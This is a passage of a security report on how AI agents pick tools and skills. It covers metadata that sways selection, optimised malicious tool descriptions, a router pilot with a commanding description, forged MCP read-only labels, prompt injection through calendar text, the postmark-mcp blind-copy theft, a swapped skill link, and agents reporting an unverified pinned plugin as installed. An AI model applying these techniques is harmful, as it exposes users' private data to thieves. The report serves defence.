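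A year later, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, ran a similar experiment with 100 real skills from the registry ClawHub. They made four variants of each skill, each with one addition: a claim of quality, an instruction to choose the skill, a claim of active maintenance or a claim of security. An agent then chose between the original and a variant for five realistic requests per skill. Across four models, including GPT-5, the agent chose the variant in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from an indifferent agent. Claims of quality and instructions to choose the skill had the strongest effects, but claims of maintenance and security also moved choices towards the variant.

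The 77.6% may overstate the effect of the claims. In the examples that Saha and colleagues print, the variant also has "-pro" added to its name, and it comes first in the only list of candidates they print. Either the name or the position could account for some of the choices.

These results seem to conflict with *BiasBusters*, which found almost no relation between the number of promotional words in a description and how often models chose the service. The likely explanation is that real services differ in many ways, and a word such as "efficient" is a small part of the text. In the paired experiments, the added claim was almost the only difference between the candidates, so it determined which one the model chose. Self-praise therefore probably works best when tools are otherwise nearly identical. An attacker can create that situation by copying a legitimate tool's description and adding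 a sentence of praise.

### Descriptions optimised to win

An attacker can also test different wordings until one works. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write names, descriptions and input schemas for a malicious tool. They measured how often an agent picked each version and based the next round on the versions it picked most often. The finished metadata was valid and contained no hidden commands.

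They tested the attack in ten simulated settings, such as managing investments, on four models that are now old. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, the agent called the malicious tool in 81% to 95% of cases. Without that knowledge, the rate was 83% on Gemma 3 and 77% on Llama 3.3, but only 39% on Qwen2.5 and 23% on GPT-4o-mini. Optimising the metadata through repeated testing added only 4 to 12 percentage points when the attacker knew the field, because metadata that a language model wrote without this testing already succeeded in 72% to 90% of those cases.

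When the attacker knew the field, the three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so the user usually had no reason to suspect anything. Meanwhile, the tool collected personal details that the agent's instructions had marked as confidential. Adding a rule to reject suspicious tools reduced the success of these attacks by at most 6.6 points, because little in the wording looked suspicious. Asking whether the tool needed the personal details would have been a better test.

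A small share of harmful tools can be much more dangerous if agents tend to choose them over other tools. Suppose again that 2% of the tools in a catalogue are harmful, and that ten suitable tools are on the shortlist. An agent that picks at random has a 2% chance of choosing a harmful one. If it always picks a harmful tool when the shortlist contains one, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That is above 5.3%, the chance of harm beyond which the agent in the earlier example should refuse a tool even for restricted use.

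Attackers can also target the search step, where some systems use a router, a model that decides which tools the agent will see. In a small pilot, *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) added one attacker's tool to a catalogue and ran 39 tasks. When the tool's description openly ordered the reader to select it for every task, a general-purpose language model acting as the router included it in all 39. A smaller router trained to score each tool separately still included it in 62% of tasks. The general-purpose model never included the tool when the description used either of two softer wordings.

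The successful wording was a command, so the pilot is weak evidence about ordinary praise. It also used only one malicious tool, and Rai labels the result exploratory. For the softer wordings, zero successes out of 39 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The pilot does show that a router can fail completely on a crude attack and give the agent a shortlist that already includes the attacker's tool.

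### Preferring a familiar source

Models may also favour a tool because they recognise its supposed publisher. The best evidence comes from *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on shopping, hotel booking and searches for academic papers. A separate model, which could not see where the items came from, judged how many of the user's requirements each item met. The researchers then compared items from different websites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

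Every model preferred some websites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. The preference often outweighed quality. The researchers paired items so that one met one fewer requirement than the other. When the agent selected only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a preferred website and the better one came from a disfavoured website. With the websites swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. Both figures are medians across models and areas.

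To test whether the website label itself mattered, Song and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of items and left the rest of the text unchanged. The same items did better under the preferred label for every model in every area, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

One cause may be a useful shortcut that models learn during training. The researchers trained three small models on pairs of products labelled with invented website names. When one name accompanied the better product 80% of the time, the models later chose that name in 70% to 75% of pairs where both products were equally good. When each name accompanied the better product half the time, the models showed almost no preference.

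The experiment did not test tool choice, so applying its result to tool publishers is an inference. But relying on a source's reputation would be riskier with tools. A web address identifies the site an item came from, while a server's name for itself is unverified, so an attacker could pick one that models already favor. A publisher's good record is a sensible reason to prefer its tool only if the host has confirmed that the tool comes from that publisher.

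Telling a model to ignore the source may not help much. In a shopping test where the price was missing, telling the model that the website had no bearing on price changed the preferred website's share by at most 1.3 points. Giving both products the same acceptable price reduced that share by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model.

### Stars and downloads

A star count in a tool's description is only a claim by the publisher. A star or download count that the host retrieves from GitHub or a registry is better evidence, but it shows only that accounts starred the tool or that computers downloaded it.

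Star and download counts often disagree. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of software kits for building agents, ranks AutoGen third by stars but thirteenth by downloads. Strands Agents has about 5.1 million downloads a month but only 5,700 stars. The study attributes the pattern of many downloads and few stars in newer company-backed kits to automated builds and cloud deployments, which download a package without anyone choosing it each time. A dishonest publisher could also automate downloads of its own package and create accounts to star it.

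A few hundred fake downloads may give a new skill most of the ranking advantage that a very popular skill gets from its downloads. To imitate ClawHub's search, Saha and colleagues used a score that adds two measures of how well a skill matches the query to 0.08 × log(1 + downloads). Because of the logarithm, early downloads count the most. Going from zero to 579 downloads, the average in their sample of 3,000 skills, adds about 1.5 times as much to the score as going from 579 to 41,665, the highest count among the 100 skills they studied.

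A tool's popularity has some value, because more users have the chance to notice a problem. But the agent would need to know that the users were real and that they had used the version it is being offered.

### Wording as evidence of fit

An agent should give almost no weight to a tool description's claim that the tool is trustworthy, because a dishonest publisher can easily write one. The same applies to claims about quality, maintenance and popularity until the host has checked them elsewhere. For example, a registry's release history can show whether a tool has had recent updates. Telling models to ignore such claims works poorly, so a host might do better to remove the claims before the model reads them.

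An agent should not discount the whole description, because wording also carries information about whether a tool fits the task. Li and colleagues tested five newer models on tools that differed in only one part of their metadata. Renaming an email tool's recipient field from `to` to `recipient_id` reduced the tool's share of the choices to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal account number, and the user had supplied an email address. When the user asked to copy in another person and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool, even when it came second in the list.

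A false statement about fit is also easier to expose. An agent can find out that a tool has no way to copy in another person by trying to do it, but it may never discover that a claim of security is false. A good fit is still no evidence that the tool is safe, and publishers can tailor honest-sounding text to likely requests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, raised a skill's average selection rate from 15% to 27% by changing only its description, without using praise or commands.

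An agent can therefore use the description to decide which tools could do the job, then choose among them on other grounds. Blankenstein and colleagues tested a simple form of this, in which a small model listed the suitable services and the system picked one at random. Of the services the model listed, 99.6% were suitable, and it found 88.6% of all the suitable ones. Picking at random greatly reduced the bias, but if one of five listed tools were harmful, the system would still pick it one time in five. It would be safer to prefer a tool that the user's organisation has already tested, and to pick at random only when such tests give no reason to prefer one candidate.

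## The read-only label: declared behaviour and requested permissions

An agent choosing a tool needs to know what a call might change as well as what the tool is for. MCP has four optional labels for this, called annotations, which the publisher sets for each tool. They joined the protocol in March 2025. A year later Model Context Protocol's maintainers published a blog post explaining what each label means and how a host might use it:

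| Label | Question it answers | Assumed if missing | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation prompt if yes |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | Warn the user if yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
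| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside systems? | Yes | Check the results for hostile text if yes |

The defaults are cautious. The weather tool in the protocol's example has no labels, so a host that follows the defaults has to assume it might delete something.

A read-only tool can still do harm, because it can reveal information without changing anything. A web search sends the query to an outside company, and the read-only label remains accurate even if the agent has put the user's medical diagnosis in the query.

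The labels are also coarse. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Having overspent, it cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Knowing beforehand which booking it could cancel would have helped, but none of the four labels covers this. The safe-to-repeat label addresses a related problem, in which a payment call times out, the agent tries again and the user pays twice. Trofimov and Novikov list eight kinds of failure like these and work out what a tool would have to offer to rule out each one. The labels could not fully express any of those requirements.

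### The dispute over untrusted labels

The specification requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wrote that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even a display title.

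The maintainers compromised by calling all the labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. *Class ToolAnnotations*, from the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its C# software kit, is closer to Hosmer's position. It warns clients never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers.

The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. A host that follows them already treats an unlabelled tool as the most dangerous kind, so a label can only change the host's behaviour by making the tool look safer, and a dishonest publisher can forge such a label with a single word. A warning label is more believable, but it helps only if the host is less cautious than the defaults. As with other metadata, labels from an unknown publisher should only make a host more cautious.

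Spahr-Summers's question has a better answer when the host has some other reason to trust the server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can skip the prompt for a tool labelled read-only, because its own employees wrote the label. According to the maintainers, however, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions. A user who installs a server to try it out may therefore have vouched for all its labels without reading any.

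### What publishers and hosts do with the labels

Many publishers never set the labels. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from those in the official registry that run on the user's machine and come from npm, a catalogue of JavaScript packages. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no labels. Every server that offered tools had labels on either all of them (72 servers) or none (122). A missing label therefore probably reflects the publisher's habits more than the tool itself.

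Providers of hosted services may be more diligent about labelling their tools. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the same registry and found that the labels were widely used.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 41 open-source hosts and agent software kits to see what happens by default when an agent calls a tool. In 39 of them, labelling a tool destructive made no difference, because the host either asked the user anyway or never asked. Qwen Code left the decision to a model. Only Codex CLI, a coding assistant, had a fixed rule that used the destructive label. It skips the prompt if a tool is labelled read-only and not destructive, or if it is labelled non-destructive and confined to a closed system. The code editor VS Code ignores the destructive label but skips its prompt for tools labelled read-only. A false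 label could therefore remove the prompt in Codex CLI or VS Code.

Yao and colleagues also estimated what would change if hosts followed the cautious defaults. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application asked the user unless a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. Applications would also interrupt users much more often. Among tools that an automatic filter wrongly flagged as destructive, the share that triggered a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

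The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with a wrong, reassuring label. The filter missed many destructive tools, and including them would raise the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Since the study assumes honest publishers, these figures measure ordinary mislabelling and don't account for attackers, who would add the reassuring label on purpose.

### What became of the proposals for new labels

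Five proposals for new labels or closely related features were open in March 2026. Two were broad: one, written by contributors from GitHub and OpenAI, concerned trust and sensitivity, and the other concerned labels for governance and user interfaces. The three smaller proposals would each have added one label, for unsafe output, secrets and trusted tools respectively.

None of these proposals had become part of the protocol by its July 2026 revision. Model Context Protocol's list of changes for that revision includes no new behaviour label. The two broad proposals were still drafts in April, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the founding document of a group set up to discuss them. The three smaller ones were not on the group's agenda. They may have lapsed, since proposals close under Model Context Protocol's rules if they have no sponsor after 180 days. In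 late November, the charter still listed whether the protocol needs more labels as an open question.

The proposal on trust and sensitivity would mark the data that tools return as well as the tools themselves. A summary posted under Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* lists marks for results that are sensitive, private, from outside or possibly malicious, and rules for keeping the sensitivity marks attached as the data moves through a session. A host could then notice when an agent was about to send private data to an outside service, though it would still have to decide whether to believe a server's marks.

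### Comparing the request with the task

A tool's requests for access are often better evidence than its labels, because an attacker often needs that access. An agent can check these requests in three steps.

The agent should list what the task needs before reading the tool's description, because a well-written description can make extra access seem normal.

The agent then lists what the tool requires. The parameters are in the input schema. An MCP tool entry has no field for credentials, file access or network access, so requests for these may instead appear in the setup instructions, on a sign-in page or in the settings the host uses to confine the server.

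Finally, the agent examines each item that is on the second list but not the first. It asks whether a feature of the tool explains the request, whether the user wants that feature, and whether a narrower permission would do.

Suppose a user asks whether it is raining in New York. The agent finds a tool with the same entry as the protocol's weather example, but the setup instructions require a token, a secret string that would give the tool access to the user's mailbox.

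| Kind of access | The task needs | The tool asks for | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A place | `location` | None |
| Credentials | At most a key for the weather service | A mailbox token | The mailbox token |
| Files | None | None | None |
| Network | The weather service | The weather service and the mail provider | The mail provider |

The publisher may explain, for instance, that the tool reads booking confirmations so it can show the weather at the user's next destination. This could be an honest and even useful feature, but the user has already named the city, so the tool doesn't need access to the mailbox. The agent should withhold the token, and find another tool if this one won't work without it. If the user had asked about the weather at next week's hotel, the agent could find the booking with an email tool it already trusted and give the weather tool only the name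 of the city.

An agent may have to repeat the comparison during a call. The current Model Context Protocol specification lets a server answer a call by asking for more input, and the protocol's example is a weather tool that asks for the user's GitHub username. The example is meant to show the message format, but a GitHub username has no bearing on the weather, and an agent that had checked only the tool's entry would not have anticipated the request.

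### Lessons from Android apps

Researchers made the same comparison for Android apps more than a decade ago. WHYPER, a system from 2013, searched an app's description for sentences that explained why the app needed a permission, such as access to the user's contacts, calendar or microphone. CHABADA, from 2014, grouped apps by the topics of their descriptions and looked for apps whose code used sensitive functions unusual for their group, such as a weather app that sent text messages.

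CHABADA's approach lets an agent with a large catalogue judge what a weather tool needs by looking at what most weather tools request, instead of working it out from first principles. An attacker can write a convincing excuse for one tool's unusual request, but would have to add many similar tools to the catalogue to make that request look normal.

The comparison with Android fails on enforcement. A phone can stop an app from reading the contacts without permission, so a short list of permissions is reassuring. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't believe everything you read* that MCP servers typically run on the user's machine with broad privileges and without comparable checks. A weather server that requests no permissions may still be able to read the user's files. A modest request is good evidence only if the host limits the server to what it requested. A later section covers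 these limits.

Without such limits, someone has to look at what the code can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes an automated auditor that can either read a server's code or run the server and observe it. Its test set included nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Reading the code exposed both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, a language the auditor could not yet parse well. Running the servers exposed all nine. Because every one of these servers was vulnerable, the results don't measure how often the auditor would flag a harmless one.

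### When harmless tools become dangerous together

A tool that passes the permission test can still be dangerous because of the other tools the agent has. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, which together make data theft possible. An attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by reading the private data and sending it out.

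The maintainers' post mentions a demonstration of this with a calendar server and a tool that runs code. The attacker put text in the description of a calendar event. Neither tool had to be malicious, since the attacker only needed to get an event in front of the agent.

An agent that can search email can easily end up with all three capabilities. The search tool provides two of them, because a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can send text to it. Any tool that can send data to a stranger adds the third. A tool that fetches web pages can do this, because the agent can put stolen text in the address it requests. The weather tool sends data only to the weather service. An agent could be tricked into writing a password in the location field, but an outside attacker would need access to the service's records to get the password.

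The risk of a new tool therefore depends on the session. Under the threshold rule, an agent can tolerate more doubt when it has less to lose, so it could accept a tool in a session with no private data but refuse the same tool when the session includes the user's mailbox.

The maintainers quote a rule for hosts suggested by a reader of Willison's newsletter. Once a session has taken in untrusted content, the host should block any action that could send data out, or ask a person first. To apply the rule, the host must identify which tools provide each of the three capabilities. The current labels aren't enough, because none marks access to private data and the outside-systems label doesn't distinguish between receiving text and sending it. The host can do better by recording what it grants each server, such as a mailbox token for one and internet access for another, whatever their labels are.

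### How often descriptions and code disagree

A tool's code may also do something its description leaves out. Li, Ma and colleagues compared the documentation and code of 10,240 MCP servers and found substantial mismatches in about 13%. One server, zerops-mcp, was documented as a read-only GitHub integration, but its code included a function that changes user information. Another provided access to a share-trading service and could place and cancel orders, which its documentation omitted. The worst mismatches were rare among the most popular tools, although some widely used servers differed from their documentation.

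Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, made a more detailed study in which they compared individual tools. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and sorted the mismatches into seven types, which they illustrate with a tool for searching files:

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
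| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Wrong function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Heavy use of resources | Search local files by name | First indexes the whole disk |
| Undeclared change | Search local files by name | Gives every user of the machine full access to the folder |
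| Data leak | Search local files by name | Also uploads the query |

The detector DCIChecker first collects the code behind each tool. It starts from the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, follows calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and picks out sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares this code with the tool's description.

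The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked whether description and code were consistent, it caught only 47.2% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but 21.2% of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. DCIChecker uses both questions and, if the answers disagree, has the model review the reasons for each and decide. This method caught 97.5% of the mismatches in the sample, and 96% of the tools it flagged had one. Two scanners built to find security problems in MCP servers caught 25% and 11% of the same mismatches.

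The 97.5% is probably too high for the whole collection, because the sample had equal numbers of tools that DCIChecker had flagged and cleared. The researchers found 8 false alarms among the 200 flagged tools and 5 missed mismatches among the 200 cleared ones. In the full collection, DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools and cleared 15,123. If the same error rates apply, about 1,830 of the flagged tools have real mismatches and DCIChecker missed about 380 more, so it caught about 83% of them. This estimate is rough because it relies on only five misses.

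The 1,907 flagged tools were 11.2% of the tools that had a description and 9.9% of all tools, since 2,170 had no description. Correcting for estimated misses and false alarms would raise the share among described tools to about 13%. Flagged tools appeared on 35% of the servers, but the 8.3% of servers with three or more accounted for 60.3% of the flagged tools.

Most of these mismatches would waste an agent's time without endangering the user's data. Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects, which include the last three types in the table, made up 24.8% of cases, or roughly 2.8% of all tools with descriptions.

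### Careless and malicious mismatches

Shi and colleagues did not try to establish what each publisher intended, but much of the pattern looks like carelessness. One of the Python software kit's modes turns a programmer's comment into the tool's description, so an outdated comment can mislead every agent that reads it. On servers with several flagged tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common type of mismatch, which suggests that programmers were repeating their own habits. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. A copying error is the most likely cause, since it is hard to see what anyone would gain from that mismatch.

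Other cases are harder to judge. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploaded them to an external service. A programmer may have switched to an online converter and forgotten to update the description, or a thief may have written "local" to attract confidential documents. Another tool was described as requiring the user to approve each trade, but its code submitted orders immediately. The programmer may never have finished the approval step. Malice is more likely when the hidden behaviour benefits the publisher and the description specifically rules it out, but neither sign is proof.

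If a tool labelled read-only sends a user's document to a stranger, the user is harmed whether the publisher was careless or malicious, but the cause affects what the agent and its host should do next. A careless publisher may fix the mismatch after a report, and its other tools probably need checking for the same mistake. If the mismatch is malicious, the host should remove everything from that publisher.

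A malicious publisher is also much more likely to evade a code check, because it can publish clean code for inspection and run something else on its own server. Afsar found that 49.7% of the servers in the official registry in August 2026 were available only as remote services, so an agent's host could not inspect the code they were running. For these tools, the agent's side has to rely on evidence about the publisher, limits on what the tool receives, or trial calls to check whether the tool behaves as described.

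## A copied email tool and a swapped skill: what publisher and past review prove

Evidence about a publisher helps an agent only if the tool really comes from that publisher, and a past review helps only if the tool hasn't changed since. In September 2025, an email tool met neither condition. The Hacker News (2025) described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

Companies use Postmark to send email from their own software. Postmark had an official MCP server, with its code on GitHub. An outside developer copied that code and published it under the same name, `postmark-mcp`, on npm, a catalogue of JavaScript packages. The copy worked, and could send emails with or without a template, list the templates and fetch delivery statistics.

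Koi, the security firm that discovered the theft, traced it to a single line added in version 1.0.16. The line put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of outgoing email, where recipients could not see it. Koi wrote that the package copied every email, but this may be an overstatement. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, in which the line appears in the tool for ordinary emails but not in the tool for templated ones.

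Koi also described 15 clean versions and warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes harmful. This one was clean for about two days. According to Snyk, the developer published version 1.0.0 on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September. The harmful version also came out on the 17th. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package without replying, and it was gone from npm by 25 September. Copies already installed kept running.

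The number of victims is uncertain. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads, which includes the clean versions and any downloads by automated systems. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi called this a guess, and it depends on every active download belonging to a different organisation.

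### Signs that could have exposed the copy

An agent using the tool had almost no chance of noticing the theft. In the code Snyk published, the `sendEmail` entry has no description, only a name and eight parameters, none for blind copies. After each call, the server returned a success message that listed the recipient and subject but not the extra address. A check that compares a tool's description with its code would also have had very little to compare.

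The permission test would not have helped either, because the server required only a Postmark key and a sender's address, which any Postmark tool needs. Limiting its network access to Postmark would also have failed, because the server passed each email to Postmark with the hidden address attached, and Postmark delivered both copies. For the same reason, Snyk's advice to block the developer's domain on the user's own network would probably not have stopped the copies.

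The evidence about who had published the package was better:

| Cue | What a check would have found | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Package name | The same name as the official project | None, because Postmark had not claimed it on npm |
| Package description | "Universal Postmark MCP server using official SDK" | None, although it sounds like an endorsement |
| Developer's history | A real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, according to Koi | Reassuring, and wrong |
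| Publisher's account | `phanpak`, with 31 other packages | A reason to ask why Postmark was not the publisher |
| Age | Two days when the harmful version appeared | A reason to wait |
| Postmark's own documentation | No official npm package to list | Enough to refuse |

The description is true but misleading. The package did use Postmark's official software kit, as any outside programmer can, but a hurried reader could think the package itself was official.

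By itself, a stranger's account is weak evidence against a tool, since independent programmers write many honest tools for other companies' services. It is stronger evidence when the package uses the company's own name. Even then, an agent should not rely on finding the same word in the package and account names. Postmark's official code was in the GitHub account of its owner, ActiveCampaign, so an agent that required "postmark" in the account name would have rejected the real project and could have accepted an impostor called something like "postmark-tools".

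The best place to check whether a tool comes from a company is that company's official documentation. In its statement on the incident, Postmark said it had not published its MCP server on npm before then and had no involvement with the package. It told users to avoid anything that claims to come from Postmark but does not appear in its official documentation.

Suppose 5% of the packages presented as a company's own are impostors, and the company's documentation lists 90% of the genuine ones and no impostors. A listed package is then genuine. An unlisted one has about a 34% chance of being an impostor (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1)), far above the 5.3% at which the agent in the earlier example should refuse even restricted use. The agent has to reach the documentation through an address the user or host already has, because a link in the package could lead to a forged page.

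This check can also be unavailable when people need it most. The official GitHub project disappeared around the time Snyk published its warning, and Snyk could not tell at first whether an attacker had compromised that project too. An agent that cannot find the official project should wait or ask the user.

### What a verified name proves

A registry can do part of this work by checking who controls a name before anyone publishes under it. The official MCP Registry, whose backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft, makes every publisher log in and ties the first half of each server's name to that login. MCP Registry, its guide to authentication, describes three methods:

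| Method | What the publisher does | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub login | Signs in to a GitHub account | `io.github.alice/weather-server` |
| DNS record | Puts a public key in the domain's DNS settings, which direct traffic for that domain | `com.example/weather-server` |
| File on the domain | Puts a public key in a file at a fixed address on the website | `com.example/weather-server` |

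The two domain methods rely on a pair of matching keys. The publisher keeps the private key and posts the public one on its domain. To log in, the publisher signs the current time with the private key, and the registry fetches the public key from the domain to verify the signature. Someone who doesn't control the domain can't post a key there, so they can't publish under its name.

The registry requires anyone publishing under an organisation's GitHub name to be an owner of that organisation. Previously, any member could publish a server under the organisation's name or overwrite an existing one. The registry's interactive GitHub login currently can't confirm ownership, so even an owner who uses it can publish only under a personal name. A company's genuine server might therefore appear under an employee's account, and an agent shouldn't treat a personal name as proof of impersonation.

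The check shows that the publisher of `io.github.alice/weather-server` controlled the GitHub account `alice` when publishing. It doesn't show that Alice has any connection to a weather service, because Alice chose the part of the name after the slash. The developer of the Postmark copy could not have published under Postmark's domain, but could have registered a server called `postmark-mcp` under a personal GitHub account and passed the check.

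Every publisher in the registry has passed this check, so passing it doesn't distinguish harmless tools from harmful ones. The check is useful when the agent already knows which name to expect. If the user's organisation has an account with a weather company at `example.com`, a server name beginning with `com.example/` is good evidence that the company is involved. A lookalike domain with an extra word or a swapped letter would also pass, so the host has to compare the whole domain with one it already knows.

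Hosts can easily discard this evidence. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* prints the entry for the company's own server, which has the verified name `io.github.safedep/vet-mcp` and the more readable title "SafeDep Vet MCP". A host that shows only the title omits the name that the registry verified. Showing both would be better, though a later section discusses whether a model acts on such a label.

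An attacker can also publish under someone else's name. MCP Registry warns in its guide to automated publishing that the token a publisher receives for an organisation lets its holder publish or overwrite any server under that organisation's name. PolicyLayer's *MCP Registry OIDC Token Replay* describes a flaw in versions of the registry software before 1.7.6 that could let the operator of a rogue registry reuse a publisher's login elsewhere. PolicyLayer assumes that the public registry has installed the fix.

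### What the registry leaves to others

The official registry stores descriptions of servers and directions for finding them, but not the code. Model Context Protocol says the registry leaves security scanning to the catalogues that store the code, such as npm, and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. It also says that hosts should get their lists from those marketplaces, not directly from the registry.

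Users of the MCP Registry should assume "minimal-to-no moderation", according to its moderation policy. The maintainers remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work, but they leave up servers that have security vulnerabilities, are poor quality or do the same thing as others. Copying a company's server could count as a copyright violation, which is grounds for removal, but someone would have to notice the copy first. The policy does not mention imitating a company's name.

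When the maintainers remove an entry, they normally just mark it as deleted, and programs can still retrieve its metadata. Marketplaces are expected to copy the registry's data only occasionally, perhaps once an hour, and each decides whether to drop deleted servers. A host that finds a server in a marketplace should therefore check the server's current status in the registry before installing it.

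In the Postmark case, npm would have been responsible for the check under this division of labour, and the package stayed on npm until its own developer removed it. A listing in the official registry means that someone proved control of a name, and an agent should not treat it as evidence that anyone has inspected the code.

### The skill whose link changed

Even a real inspection covers only what the reviewer saw. In June 2026, AIR, a firm that sells security products for AI agents, built a skill to demonstrate this. According to Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026), the skill looked harmless, and AIR got it into popular marketplaces and advertised it. The skill relied on a link to outside content, and after it passed the checks, AIR replaced that content without having to change the skill's own file.

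Some parts of this story are better supported than others. Hoppe traced the skill on GitHub through the request to add it to a collection, the review of that request and the file itself, so the account of how it got in does not depend on AIR alone. Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. That is easy to believe, since a scanner would find nothing wrong in a harmless file.

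The number of agents affected is AIR's own figure. Constantin wrote only that AIR "says it reached 26,000 agents". By September, AIR was claiming in *Plugin4Shell* to have "seized control" of more than 26,000. Reaching an agent is different from controlling it, because an agent that fetches a page may ignore the instructions on it. A single user may also account for several agents, and AIR has a commercial reason to prefer the larger claim. But the weakness would still exist if the true number were a few hundred.

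Linked content can turn harmful even if the skill's author never intended it. Programmers often put invented web addresses in examples, and someone else can later register those addresses. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security firm Manifold Security found such addresses sending visitors to scams. The addresses appeared in 349 skills and 359,000 other files on GitHub. The sites hid the redirects from some visitors, and Manifold observed them on Macs, so a scanner on another system might have opened the same link and found nothing wrong.

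Someone else can also take over a skill's repository, the online folder where a project keeps its code and its history. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked this way, affecting 134,000 agents by its own count. In these cases, the publisher's good record belonged to someone who no longer controlled the skill.

An agent can spot part of this risk before using a skill by checking whether the skill directs it to fetch and follow further instructions. Links to background reading are normal, but a review of the skill doesn't cover instructions stored elsewhere. The host could copy the linked text into the skill, review it all and block the live link. If the text has to stay online because it changes often, the past review is not evidence of what the agent will read today.

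### A pinned version that nobody verified

The usual defence against later changes is to pin a tool, which means approving one exact version and installing only that. Marketplaces for coding agents do this with plugins, which are packages of add-ons such as skills. A marketplace's catalogue lists where to fetch each plugin and can include a 40-character code that identifies one exact snapshot of the repository. Any change to the contents produces a different code.

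In September 2026, AIR reported a flaw in this defence and named it Plugin4Shell. The flaw affected Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each requested the pinned snapshot but did not check which snapshot it received. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the same request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. The attacker might be the original author, someone who had stolen the author's account, or a new owner of the repository.

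*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix. After fetching a plugin, the agent checks that the snapshot it received is the pinned one and stops if it isn't. AIR points out that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem for its users, because the mistake happens inside the agent after the marketplace's role ends.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September and found the following:

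| Agent | First fixed version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.146.0 | The public list of changes describes the new check, and AIR tested it |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No public change that adds the check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR that it was retiring the product |

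Microsoft, which owns GitHub, may have fixed Copilot since then. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation describes a pinned plugin as immune to this kind of later change, so a careful reader would have had no reason to doubt this protection. Claude Code's users received a fix in June, but anyone who reads release notes to decide whether to update would not have known that it mattered.

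AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because an agent could install the changed code without any action by the user. Its headline figure of millions of affected agents is an estimate of how many were exposed, not a count of victims.

A pin should be among the hardest cues to forge, because the host can check it without relying on the publisher's word. But in this case, four large companies each built an agent that displayed the pin without checking it.

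### Comparing today's entry with the approved one

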